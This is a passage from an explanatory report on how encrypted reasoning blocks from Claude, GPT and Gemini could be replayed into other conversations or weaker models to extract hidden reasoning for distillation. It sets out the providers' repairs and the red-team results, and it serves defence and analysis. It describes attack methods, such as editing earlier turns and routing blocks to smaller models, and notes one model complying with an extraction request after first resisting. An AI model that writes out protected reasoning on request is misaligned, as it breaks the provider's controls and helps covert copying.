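where $H$ is a hash function, $s$ identifies the session, $R_n$ is the reasoning in the previous block and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. The salts are extra values mixed into the hashes, presumably to make it harder for anyone to guess the reasoning and confirm the guess. The formula does not include the customer's messages, so correcting the typo in turn 10 would leave all 40 blocks valid. By the same token, an attacker who had the full run of blocks could rewrite the messages around them.

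Deleting a block is harder to handle, because the next block's label depends on it. If a provider required every block to follow its exact predecessor, each deletion would mean recalculating all the later labels. The researchers prefer to require only that the surviving blocks be in the right order. They suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The server keeps that last hash, or a few from just below it, and can use them to check the surviving blocks after a deletion. The server would no longer be completely stateless, but it would store a few short values per session instead of the reasoning.

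The proposal also bars a server from accepting the same block twice, even within one session. This rule cannot work as written, because customers of a stateless API resend the earlier blocks with every request. By turn 40, a customer has legitimately resent the first turn's block 39 times. A provider could enforce a version of the rule by recording which session each block belonged to, but providers gave the blocks to customers partly to avoid keeping such records.

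The looser scheme also lets customers switch to cheaper models mid-conversation, so the researchers acknowledge that someone could replay an entire conversation, in order, into a compatible model and have it copy out the reasoning. They argue that this is much harder to do at scale, because a single captured block is no longer enough. That hinders someone collecting stray blocks, but a distiller who generated the conversations has them in full. The provider still needs the restriction on models to stop that attacker.

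### Other repairs

The study's most thorough suggestion is to keep the reasoning on the server and give the customer a random identifier. Panfilov and colleagues say this rules out replay and extraction altogether, but that is true only if the server also checks who is using the identifier, in which conversation and with which model. Otherwise a customer could attach the identifier for a strong model's reasoning to a request to a smaller model, and the server would fetch the reasoning just as it used to decrypt it. Storing the reasoning on the server also makes these checks easier, and deleting it makes every published copy of its identifier useless.

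The more complicated API and the customers who do not allow the provider to keep their data are probably bigger obstacles than the cost of storage. An encrypted block in an illustration in the Snyk account is about 36,000 characters long. A billion blocks of that size would take up around 36 terabytes before backups, which is modest for companies like these.

A provider could also discard the reasoning after each turn, so that the model starts the next turn with only the visible conversation. Some providers already offer this, and recent versions of Qwen, a family of open models, have a setting for it. But a turn may include several calls to tools on the customer's computer, and with a stateless API the reasoning still has to carry over from one call to the next. Discarding it between turns would therefore reduce the number of blocks in circulation but not eliminate them.

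Revocation means refusing particular blocks, or all blocks made with a particular key. A server might detect one block turning up in many unrelated sessions, or an account sending an unusual number of blocks that fail to decrypt, and cancel the blocks involved. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the company can ignore a block if the account that made it is no longer in good standing and a different account sends it. Revocation affects few honest customers, but it starts only after someone notices the abuse.

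Retiring the old keys is also the only remedy for blocks that people published before the patches. Those blocks carry no record of their account or conversation, so a new check has nothing to compare. The provider has to refuse everything made with the old keys, which also cuts off customers who had paused a session and meant to resume it. Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks, and customers can exchange old ones for new after proving that the original session was theirs. That proof would have to come from somewhere other than the block. The old blocks would also remain open to replay until the period ended.

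Finally, providers can train models to refuse requests to copy out hidden reasoning, whether or not the block is valid. This requires no change to the blocks or to customers' programs, but it is the least certain fix because a refusal depends on how the model responds to each request. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, resisted at first but eventually complied. The study describes this training as future work.

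| Repair | What it stops | What it costs the provider | What it breaks for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie blocks to the account | Strangers decoding published logs | Very little | Moving a session to an unrelated account |
| Tie blocks to the full preceding conversation | Moving single blocks into new or rewritten conversations | New tools for compaction and other edits | Any program that changes earlier turns |
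| Restrict which models can read a block | Extraction through smaller models | Rules for every pair of models | Keeping the reasoning after some model switches |
| Keep reasoning on the server, with the same checks | The same replays, and leaks from logs after deletion | Storage and a more complicated API | Use by customers who forbid storage |
| Discard reasoning after each turn | Replay of blocks from finished turns | Possibly weaker performance on long tasks | Continuity between turns |
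| Revoke blocks or retire keys | Further use of known or old blocks | Monitoring, and a list of what to refuse | Old sessions, when a key is retired |
| Train models to refuse | Some extraction attempts, even with valid blocks | Training and testing every compatible model | Some harmless requests, if models refuse too readily |

The account check and a one-way rule between models would have been the natural place to start for a provider that had to act quickly. Together they block the two attacks that the August study carried out on a large scale, and they don't affect programs that stay with one account and one model. Tying blocks to the conversation blocks more attacks, including attempts to rewrite the conversation history that precedes a strong model's own reasoning, but it requires many developers to change how their programs work.

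## What did Anthropic change?

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), on 1 September it limited which models could read its newest models' reasoning. For new accounts, it also began checking the conversation before each reasoning block, the repair most likely to break developers' programs. Four weeks later, it added a check on the account. Anthropic had also made some changes over the summer, but it is much harder to determine exactly what they were.

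### The August protections

When Panfilov and colleagues published their study on 10 August, their attack had already stopped working. An Anthropic spokesperson referred that month to "short-term protections". The company's release notes from mid-July to the end of August cover new models, prices and developer tools, but they don't describe these protections or list any change to the handling of reasoning blocks.

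Anthropic's help article on preserved thinking, the system it introduced in September, contains a clue. It lists two kinds of defence that Anthropic already had: improved classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of distillation in customers' requests, and restrictions on moving sessions or reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

The restrictions cannot fully explain why the attack stopped working. The study's main demonstration gave Opus 4.8's reasoning to Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's current developer documentation lists those two models as able to read each other's blocks. Unless Anthropic closed that route in August and later reopened it, something else stopped the attack there. It could have been better detection of requests for reasoning or an undocumented server check.

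Anthropic does document one defence of the first kind. Several models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, may refuse requests meant to draw out their internal reasoning, and the API labels these refusals as reasoning extraction. For a time Anthropic did not charge for such refusals if they came before any output. It resumed charging on 24 September, saying it measured few false positives in this category.

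### How does preserved thinking work?

Preserved thinking is Anthropic's name for the rules that determine whether Claude can use a reasoning block from an earlier turn. The main addition is the "prefix check". When a customer sends a block back, the API compares everything before it (the standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages) with the prefix the block was generated from. If they match, the reasoning goes into the model's context and the customer pays for it as input. If they don't, the API normally rejects the whole request, with an error message that the block "is bound to a different conversation".

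Suppose a developer opened an account in October and built a customer-service agent on Claude Opus 5.5. The program puts the current time in the standing instructions and updates it with every request. The first request works because it contains no blocks. The second includes the block from the first turn, but the time in the instructions is now a minute later, so the check fails and the customer gets no answer, even though the program did nothing suspicious. The developer can fix this by leaving the original instructions unchanged and adding the time in a new message.

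A developer who can't make that repair immediately can set the API to drop the failing blocks. The request then succeeds, Claude answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. In the example, Claude would lose all its earlier reasoning on every turn. Anthropic recommends this setting only as a stopgap.

Part of the cost comes from Claude working things out again, since output on Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million tokens. Dropping a block also changes the saved copy of the conversation from that point on, so the API has to process the rest again. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to process new input and $0.25 to reuse saved text. If a block is dropped near the start of a 100,000-token conversation, the input for the next request costs about $1 instead of 2.5 cents.

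Later requests should be cheap again if the program stops editing, because the API can save the version without the block. Requests from the program with the clock would still cost the full price, as they would have before the check existed.

On accounts where Anthropic does not enforce the check, a block that fails it still reaches the model. Since 14 September, developers with these accounts have been able to ask the API to report the mismatches. They can use the reports to find edits made by their own programs before they turn enforcement on or move to a model that requires it.

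### Which models and accounts have the check?

Coverage depends on the model and, for most models, on when the customer opened the account. The cut-off is 00:00 UTC on 31 August 2026. The table combines the coverage in Anthropic's help article with the dates in its release notes.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts created on or after 31 August | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Check applies | Does not apply |
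| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Check applies | Does not apply |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Check applies | Does not apply |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Check applies | Does not apply |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Check applies | Check applies |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Check applies | Check applies |

Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply the check to every account. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. The same dates apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code or Claude.ai, don't have to do anything, because those products manage the blocks.

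Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation there. That is plausible, since a distiller whose account is banned has to open a new one, and any account opened since August is subject to the check. But the cut-off also exempts distillers who still have older accounts that Anthropic has not caught.

The help article's table omits Mythos 5.1, although the developer documentation counts it among the models with preserved thinking. Neither source lists Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 or any earlier model. These models have no prefix check for old or new accounts. The main rule for their blocks is the one that sets which models can read which models' blocks.

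Anthropic can also ignore blocks from accounts that are no longer in good standing when a request goes to the unlisted models Fable 5, Mythos 5 or Opus 5, or to the newer models in the table. This safeguard doesn't cover requests to Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Haiku 4.5.

This coverage is hard to reconcile with an August statement that Claude's blocks now verified only in their own conversation. Anthropic did not announce a check on the conversation until September, and that check covered new accounts on the newest models. If a customer with an older account edits a conversation on Fable 5.1 without changing the settings, the API still passes the affected blocks to the model unchanged. The August statement may have been true of a temporary measure. It matches the documented system only for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for newer accounts on the other models in the table.

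### Blocks that work in only one account

The prefix check compares texts, so it does not detect when someone sends a conversation that another person had. Anthropic covers that case with a separate rule that blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account. The rule has no exemption for older accounts.

Whether a model has it also appears to depend on release date rather than strength. Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, was the first model to have it, and every model in the table released since then has it too. Opus 5.5, which is stronger than Sonnet 5.5 but came out six days earlier, doesn't have it, and neither does Fable 5.1.

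An "account" here is usually a whole organisation. On Amazon Bedrock it is an Amazon Web Services account, and on the version of Claude that Google manages it is a Google Cloud project. Anthropic automatically links accounts with the same parent organisation, so two departments of a company can usually pass a session between them and keep the reasoning.

If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it and answers the request without returning an error. The next response may take longer and use more tokens, as it would after compaction. Someone who resumes a session from a stranger's shared log can therefore continue the work, but Claude no longer has the hidden reasoning from the stranger's session. The same thing happens when someone switches accounts during a Claude Code session.

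Anthropic says one purpose of this rule is privacy. The rule helps protect the reasoning in leaked or published transcripts, like those that Panfilov and colleagues decoded. Anthropic also wants to make it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after it bans the old ones.

The rule came too late to cover the logs in the study, and Anthropic said in its Sonnet 5.5 announcement that blocks from earlier models were unaffected. Whatever the model, Anthropic now advises developers who remove a password or personal details from a history to also remove every reasoning block after the first place that information appears. Claude then has to work without that reasoning, but the developer no longer risks publishing an encrypted copy of the deleted information.

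### Reasoning no longer moves to weaker models

In July, five of the six Claude models in the study could read one another's blocks, but none of the five could read Fable 5's. Anthropic has since set a separate rule for each new model. The table lists the rules for its direct API, from Anthropic's documentation. It omits the Mythos models for simplicity. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 follow the same rules as the Fable models with the same numbers, and the two models in each pair can read each other's blocks.

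| Model that wrote the reasoning | Other models that can read it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | None |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Every Claude model |

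In the newer generation, reasoning carries over only when a customer switches to a larger model. A customer can keep the reasoning when switching from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 because a task is too hard, but not when switching from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 to save money. The age of the models also seems to matter, since Fable 5.1 can't read reasoning blocks from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which both came out after it, but Fable 5.2 can.

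The arrangement in the last row is unchanged from what the researchers found in July. Haiku 4.5 can still read Opus 4.8's reasoning, and now Haiku 5.5 can too, although that alone does not mean either model would write it out. Anthropic is gradually retiring the older models. It scheduled Sonnet 4.5, one of the six in the study, for retirement from its API on 30 November.

The API leaves out any block that the new model can't read, without returning an error or charging for the block. The omission doesn't count as an edit, so it doesn't make the other blocks in the conversation fail the prefix check.

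The rule also applies when Claude refuses a request on safety grounds and a program passes the conversation to a fallback model. None of the fallback models Anthropic permits can read the refusing model's reasoning.

### Why did Anthropic do it?

Anthropic presents the prefix check as a defence against distillation. In May it had told Green that it saw no security implications in his replays. Its help article now describes editing earlier turns of a conversation as a common, publicly documented way to extract reasoning on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not report how many distillers did this, or whether they started before the researchers published.

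Anthropic's concern about distillation predates the flaw. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

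Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the thinking behind completed answers, and Moonshot later tried to extract and rebuild Claude's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues tested one of Moonshot's Kimi models for signs of training on Claude's reasoning. But the February report doesn't describe anyone replaying encrypted blocks. Most of the exchanges came from MiniMax's campaign, which targeted coding and tool use. A distiller can learn about both from Claude's visible output, and checks on reasoning blocks wouldn't prevent that.

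The report helps explain why the new rules concentrate on new accounts and new models. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced each account as it was banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If distillers keep opening accounts and go straight to the latest model, a check that starts with new accounts and new models will catch many of them without affecting most established customers.

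Like the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also argues that copied models lack the originals' safeguards. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), it applied this argument to biology and cybersecurity, and accused another Chinese company, Zhipu, of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to stop competitors from copying Claude, and it has long supported export controls on the chips those competitors need. The February report cited the campaigns as a reason to keep the controls.

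In its October post, Anthropic gave an early estimate that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quoted the company as saying that distillers were extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. The estimate covers several methods together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix check. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects.

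### What did developers have to change?

Anthropic says that developers have legitimate reasons to edit conversations and that it will keep supporting such edits by other means. It expects compaction on the developer's own computer to be the most common reason a program needs changing. Its documentation includes a ready-made prompt that developers can give Claude Code to search their programs for edits that would fail the check.

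One of the three replacements arrived about two weeks after the check began. The feature for temporary reminders became available on 1 September, the same day as the check, and a way to add and remove tools mid-conversation had been in testing since July. Only on 14 September could developers ask Anthropic's server to summarise the older turns on demand and keep the recent ones word for word, with their reasoning still valid. For those two weeks, a developer with a new account who wanted to use that form of compaction with Fable 5.1 had to go without it or lose some reasoning. All three features started as beta versions, which Anthropic may still change.

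Fable 5.1 also no longer lets developers force the model to use a particular tool, which could break programs written for an earlier model even if they pass the check. In its checklist for moving to Fable 5.1, OpenRouter tells developers to stop forcing tool use. For the reasoning blocks, it advises them to keep sending everything back unchanged. It suggests they find where their programs edit the transcript by having the API drop mismatched blocks and logging which ones it drops.

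Established customers had more time. From September they could use Fable 5.1 without the check, which gave them about ten weeks to find and fix their edits before Fable 5.2 enforced it for everyone. They can still stay on Fable 5.1 to avoid rewriting their programs, but they pay 25% more per token than on Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. They also miss the savings from reusing more of the saved text.

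In November Anthropic began testing message threads, which store the conversation on the server so that the customer sends only new content. Anthropic introduced them to make requests smaller and responses faster, and did not present them as a security measure. They resemble the researchers' proposal to keep reasoning on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. A customer who wants to resume a session the next day still needs a copy of the conversation.

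## What did OpenAI and Google change?

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reported that the company had stopped a similar attack about two weeks before Panfilov and colleagues published their study. By late November, OpenAI's documentation explained when its API discards a reasoning block, and a second report gave test results for its newest model. Google acknowledged the researchers' findings, and their attack on Gemini stopped working, but the reason is less clear.

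### The July campaign

The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model write it out in another. According to OpenAI, they "did not break our encryption" or get direct access to stored conversations. They didn't need to, because OpenAI's server decrypted the reasoning for them, as it did for the researchers.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI called the method novel. Green had already made part of it public on 29 May, when he published his replays after OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them. Within five weeks, someone else was trying to make a model write out the contents of encrypted reasoning blocks.

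The campaign began at a low volume on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026). It jumped on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 attempted requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

At its peak, the July campaign averaged fewer than four requests per user over two days. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged more than 600 exchanges each. A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts would probably have missed the July campaign. OpenAI counted requests that fitted a "relevant extraction pattern", which suggests that it recognised the campaign by what the requests had in common.

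The two news reports differ on the final number of users. Johnson writes that it had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. The Hacker News writes that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users when it investigated further, so the campaign may not have grown at all in those three days. The 15,000 users were also not necessarily 15,000 different people. Johnson cites security experts at Google and elsewhere who say Chinese companies get thousands of accounts through black or grey markets, and OpenAI banned the accounts it considered fraudulent.

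The 16,000 requests were attempts, and many may have failed. But the operators would not have needed them all to succeed, because Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov improved a small model with 10,000 examples of reconstructed reasoning. If a little under two-thirds of the attempts at the peak had worked, the operators would have had 10,000 examples of actual reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues had shown that such an attack was possible but documented no malicious use of it. If OpenAI's account is right, thousands of accounts had already tried something similar when the study appeared. The researchers gave a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model. Neither news report says that the July operators did this, and they may instead have sent the blocks back to the model that produced them.

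The researchers were also testing OpenAI's models in early July, so some of the earliest activity could have been theirs. But their tests could not explain a peak involving thousands of users.

### Was Moonshot AI involved?

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. It said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. At one point Johnson describes these individuals as working on the company's behalf, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's that they were associated with it.

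OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop, the news site Johnson writes for, that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is a reasonable motive, since an operator who learned how OpenAI traced the accounts could avoid the same mistakes next time. But without that evidence, outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but had received no reply when it published Johnson's article, on the same day as OpenAI's report.

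Other accusations make the link more plausible. Anthropic had named Moonshot in February, and in September it accused the company of secretly passing Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. The Hacker News reports that Moonshot allegedly kept some of these exchanges to train a reasoning model. But Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Moonshot, so a second accusation from a competitor is not independent confirmation.

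The August study's test of Kimi K3 doesn't settle the matter either, because it compared Kimi's answers with reasoning from Claude, not from OpenAI's models. The campaign also could hardly have supplied training data for Kimi K3, since it peaked on 24 and 25 July and researchers had finished testing the model by 10 August.

On 8 September, three weeks before OpenAI published, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made their own accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. It named six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the advisory advised providers to detect distillation comprehensively, change their responses when they suspect it, and share intelligence.

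The advisory came too late to have prompted the July shutdown. OpenAI did follow the same approach by expanding its network monitoring and sharing information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, but it had its own reasons to do both.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, calling them factually and legally groundless. It described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, which doesn't address the charge of covertly distilling someone else's models. The reply came from the Chinese government, not the six companies.

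### What did OpenAI close first?

After the campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its signup controls and changed how it handled reasoning. The news reports differ on the main fix. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI closed a "pathway" that let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents. Johnson reported that OpenAI fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another.

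The first version describes a check on who sent the block, and the second describes a check on the conversation. OpenAI's current documentation fits the first version better, because it lists the rule against changing the preceding conversation as starting with GPT-6.2 but does not specify a starting model for the rule against using another organisation's reasoning.

A check on the sender would not by itself have stopped the researchers, who could extract reasoning they had paid for themselves. OpenAI also added checks that detect and hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning. Streaming sends an answer a few words at a time while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the complete answer acts after the customer has received most of the text. Holding back a suspicious passage gives the filter time to check it, but can also delay a harmless answer.

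These output checks, or an early limit on which models could read each block, could explain why the researchers' attack had stopped working by August. OpenAI's documentation now describes such a limit but does not give the date it took effect.

### When does the API discard reasoning?

As of 22 November, OpenAI's developer guide listed the changes that make the API remove a block before it reaches the model, and described most of them as safeguards against distillation.

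| Change since the model wrote the reasoning | Models covered | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer inserts or edits something before the block | GPT-6.2 and later | Delete whole items, or add new ones after the block |
| The request carries a different end-user identifier | GPT-6.2 and later | Use the same identifier both times, or none either time |
| The request goes to another model family, or to a less capable model in the same family | No starting model given | Move to a more capable model in the same family |
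| The request comes from another organisation, or from another workspace under a different user | No starting model given | Continue in the same organisation and workspace |

The third row shows a clear change from July. Of the 15 working combinations of different OpenAI models in the August study, nine went from an older model family to GPT-5.6. The current rules exclude all nine.

The other six transfers were between GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. If Sol is the most capable of the three and Luna the least, the rule against moving reasoning to a weaker model would still allow three of these transfers. But according to another passage in the same guide, the three models can reuse each other's reasoning, which would allow all six.

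The end-user identifier lets OpenAI's server distinguish between users in the same organisation, which a check on the organisation can't do. Suppose a tutoring company gives 10,000 students access to GPT-6.2 through its own account. Their requests all come from one organisation, so the server can detect one student's block in another student's session only if each student has a separate identifier. The company has to supply those identifiers. If it leaves them out of every request, the check passes. If it starts supplying them while sessions are under way, those sessions lose their earlier reasoning, because only the newer request has an identifier.

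These checks matter more now that OpenAI's API includes encrypted reasoning blocks by default. Developers who used the API without storage previously had to request them. A developer may therefore save and publish blocks without having chosen to collect them.

### What can developers still edit?

When a block fails a check, OpenAI's API drops the block and still answers the request, whereas Anthropic's prefix check normally rejects the request. A program written for an earlier OpenAI model therefore keeps running on GPT-6.2, but the model may have to redo the reasoning in the dropped block. A field in the response gives the reason for each removal, but developers who don't read it may notice only that the model is slower or has lost its earlier reasons for choosing an approach.

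OpenAI's rule about the preceding conversation is also looser than Anthropic's, because a program can delete an earlier item and keep the reasoning that came after it. For example, a coding agent might read a 50,000-token log file, reason about it and fix a bug. The developer can then shorten the conversation by having the program delete the whole item containing the log. But if the program replaces the log with a ten-line extract, that counts as editing the item, and GPT-6.2 loses all the reasoning that came after it.

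A single hash of the preceding text would not allow this, because a deletion would change it as much as an edit would. One design that would allow it is to give every earlier item its own fingerprint and store the list inside the encrypted block. Suppose the list is

$$(12, 45, 71, 30, 88)$$

When the block returns, the server calculates the fingerprints of the items that now come before it and checks that each one appears in the list, in the same order. If the customer has deleted the third and fourth items, the server gets $(12, 45, 88)$, which passes. If the customer has edited the fourth item, the server gets something like $(12, 45, 71, 63, 88)$, which fails because 63 isn't in the list. An inserted item fails for the same reason. With 16-byte fingerprints, a history of 200 items would add 3,200 bytes to a block. OpenAI may do it differently, but the example shows that a provider can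 permit deletions without storing the conversation.

Under this looser rule, a customer can remove context that came before a block of reasoning but cannot insert false context there. The customer can also add new messages after the block, as any continuing conversation requires. If the customer uses one of those messages to ask for the reasoning, OpenAI has to rely on the model to refuse or on a filter to catch the answer.

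Developers can make some other changes by adding to the conversation. For example, a developer who starts a session at low reasoning effort can add an item that raises the effort for a difficult step and another that lowers it afterwards. They can add new tools the same way. OpenAI says the effort setting works this way to keep the start of the conversation unchanged, so that the server can reuse its saved copy, which is cheaper. Keeping the start unchanged now also preserves the reasoning.

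### Why is compaction a separate risk?

Deleting old items is a normal part of OpenAI's compaction system, which may be one reason the rule permits it. When a conversation exceeds a length set by the developer (200,000 tokens in OpenAI's examples), the server condenses it into an encrypted compaction item. The developer can then delete everything before that item and continue the conversation. Developers can also request compaction at any point, or send the whole history to a separate service that returns a shorter one.

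Compaction items also carry reasoning. OpenAI says they contain the key state and reasoning from earlier in the conversation, in a form not intended for people to read. Under a stateless API, the customer stores them and sends them back, as with reasoning blocks. A provider therefore has to protect both. If it ties only reasoning blocks to their accounts, models and conversations, someone can still use a compaction item to move some of the same information to another account, model or conversation.

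In October 2026 the security researchers at Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's compaction.

OpenAI's compaction is safer for developers than writing their own summaries, which count as insertions and make GPT-6.2 drop any reasoning that follows them. However, compaction on request doesn't preserve tools that the developer added mid-conversation, so the developer has to supply them again. Automatic compaction does preserve them. The separate compaction service rejects any history that contains a change of reasoning effort, so the developer has to remove those changes, compact the rest and then restore the latest setting.

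### The November report

OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. It describes a layered approach that combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns, and enforcement against the accounts involved.

OpenAI now also has classifiers check the arguments of tool calls before returning those arguments to the customer, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Arguments are the parts of a tool call that the model fills in, such as the coordinates in a weather lookup. Some tools accept long passages of text as arguments, so a filter that read only the model's answer would miss any reasoning that the model put there.

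Unlike binding, a classifier works on what the model has written, so it can catch reasoning from a block that passed every check. It can also mistake legitimate text for reasoning, such as a plan or explanation that a coding agent writes to a file.

OpenAI also tested how much the exact reasoning helps someone train another model. It trained "student" models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with the exact reasoning and others with high-level summaries. It first trained them to imitate the examples, then used a small amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works as a model practises tasks. The students trained on the exact reasoning did better.

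This comparison is closer than Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's to the choice providers face, because providers already give customers summaries. It supports the view that showing a summary gives away less than the full text. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and the result on its own doesn't show how large the advantage was.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions often appears there. If customers can't see the reasoning, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it. This is a good argument against hiding reasoning, but OpenAI had hidden it since 2024. The November measures removed an unauthorised way of reading it, and customers who had relied on the summaries could see as much as before.

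### From 54.0% to 0.2%

The November report includes results from an internal red-teaming test, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

More than half of the attempts on GPT-6 Astra succeeded, even though it is newer than any of the OpenAI models in the August study. Unless the test excluded protections that ordinary customers face, the summer's repairs left a good deal of the problem unfixed before GPT-6.2.

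The newer model's rate is 270 times lower. In 16,000 attempts, the number at the peak of the July campaign, the older model would yield 8,640 pieces of reasoning and the newer one 32. A distiller who wanted 10,000 examples would need about 18,500 attempts on the older model and five million on the newer one. That many requests would cost far more and be much harder to hide.

Somebody who wants one particular secret is in a different position from a distiller, because they can keep trying on the same block. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

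$$1 - 0.998^n$$

This comes to about 18% after 100 attempts and 50% after 346. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, which makes repetition less useful, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

The precision of the 0.2% rate also depends on the number of attempts, which must have been at least about 400 to produce that figure. If there were 1,000 attempts, two succeeded, and the true rate for the same kind of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. Even 0.7% would be a large improvement on 54.0%.

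The figures don't show what caused the gain. They compare two models, and GPT-6.2 was also the first generation for which the API removed reasoning after an edit. The gain could have come from that check, from training the model to refuse, from better filters or from all three together. If it came mainly from training, the result applies only to GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers who use smaller models can't infer from it how those models would respond.

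A company's own test also includes only attacks its staff have thought of. OpenAI may have used what it learned from those attacks to improve GPT-6.2, which is sensible engineering but would make the later score overstate the model's resistance to new attacks. An outside team with a new method could get a different result. A low extraction rate also does not measure how many harmless requests the new model refuses, or how often the filters hold back ordinary text.

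### What is known about Google's fix?

In July, Gemini was the most exposed of the three systems. Google acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August the researchers could no longer make their attack work on Gemini, which is good evidence that Google changed something.

The researchers had used Gemini Robotics 1.6 to write out reasoning from other Gemini models. That attack stopped working, but its failure does not show which repair Google made. Google could have prevented the model from reading the others' thought signatures, tied signatures to an account or conversation, filtered the output, or trained the model to refuse. These repairs would protect customers differently. An account check would protect a log that somebody had already published, while a filter on one model would protect it only until an attacker found another model without the filter.

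Google also faces a constraint that OpenAI does not, because Gemini 3 models return an error if a signature is missing during tool use. If Google's server rejected a signature, Google would have to either treat it as missing and stop the request or continue without the reasoning. Developers already rely on Google's systems to handle compatibility between models, so Google could stop passing some signatures to some models without asking developers to change their programs.

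The harm from Gemini's version of the flaw is also harder to judge. The researchers' scan of public logs included no Gemini blocks, and OpenAI's report on the July campaign did not cover Google's models, although OpenAI said other companies' systems had the same vulnerability.

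## Did smaller models stay vulnerable after the patches?

There is no published evidence that smaller models kept revealing stronger models' reasoning after the providers patched the flaw. The researchers who had used smaller models to extract that reasoning tried again and failed. But they reported retrying only their existing attacks, and ruling out others would take a much broader test.

Smaller models were the weak point in July, when Panfilov and colleagues recovered stronger models' reasoning through Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got several Claude and Gemini models to write out what looks like their own reasoning, without moving an encrypted reasoning block from one model to another.

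Neither finding shows that a smaller model will still write out a stronger model's block. That would require the provider's server to pass the block to the smaller model, the model to copy out the text, and any output filter to miss it. A patch can work by preventing any one of these steps.

### What did the researchers retest?

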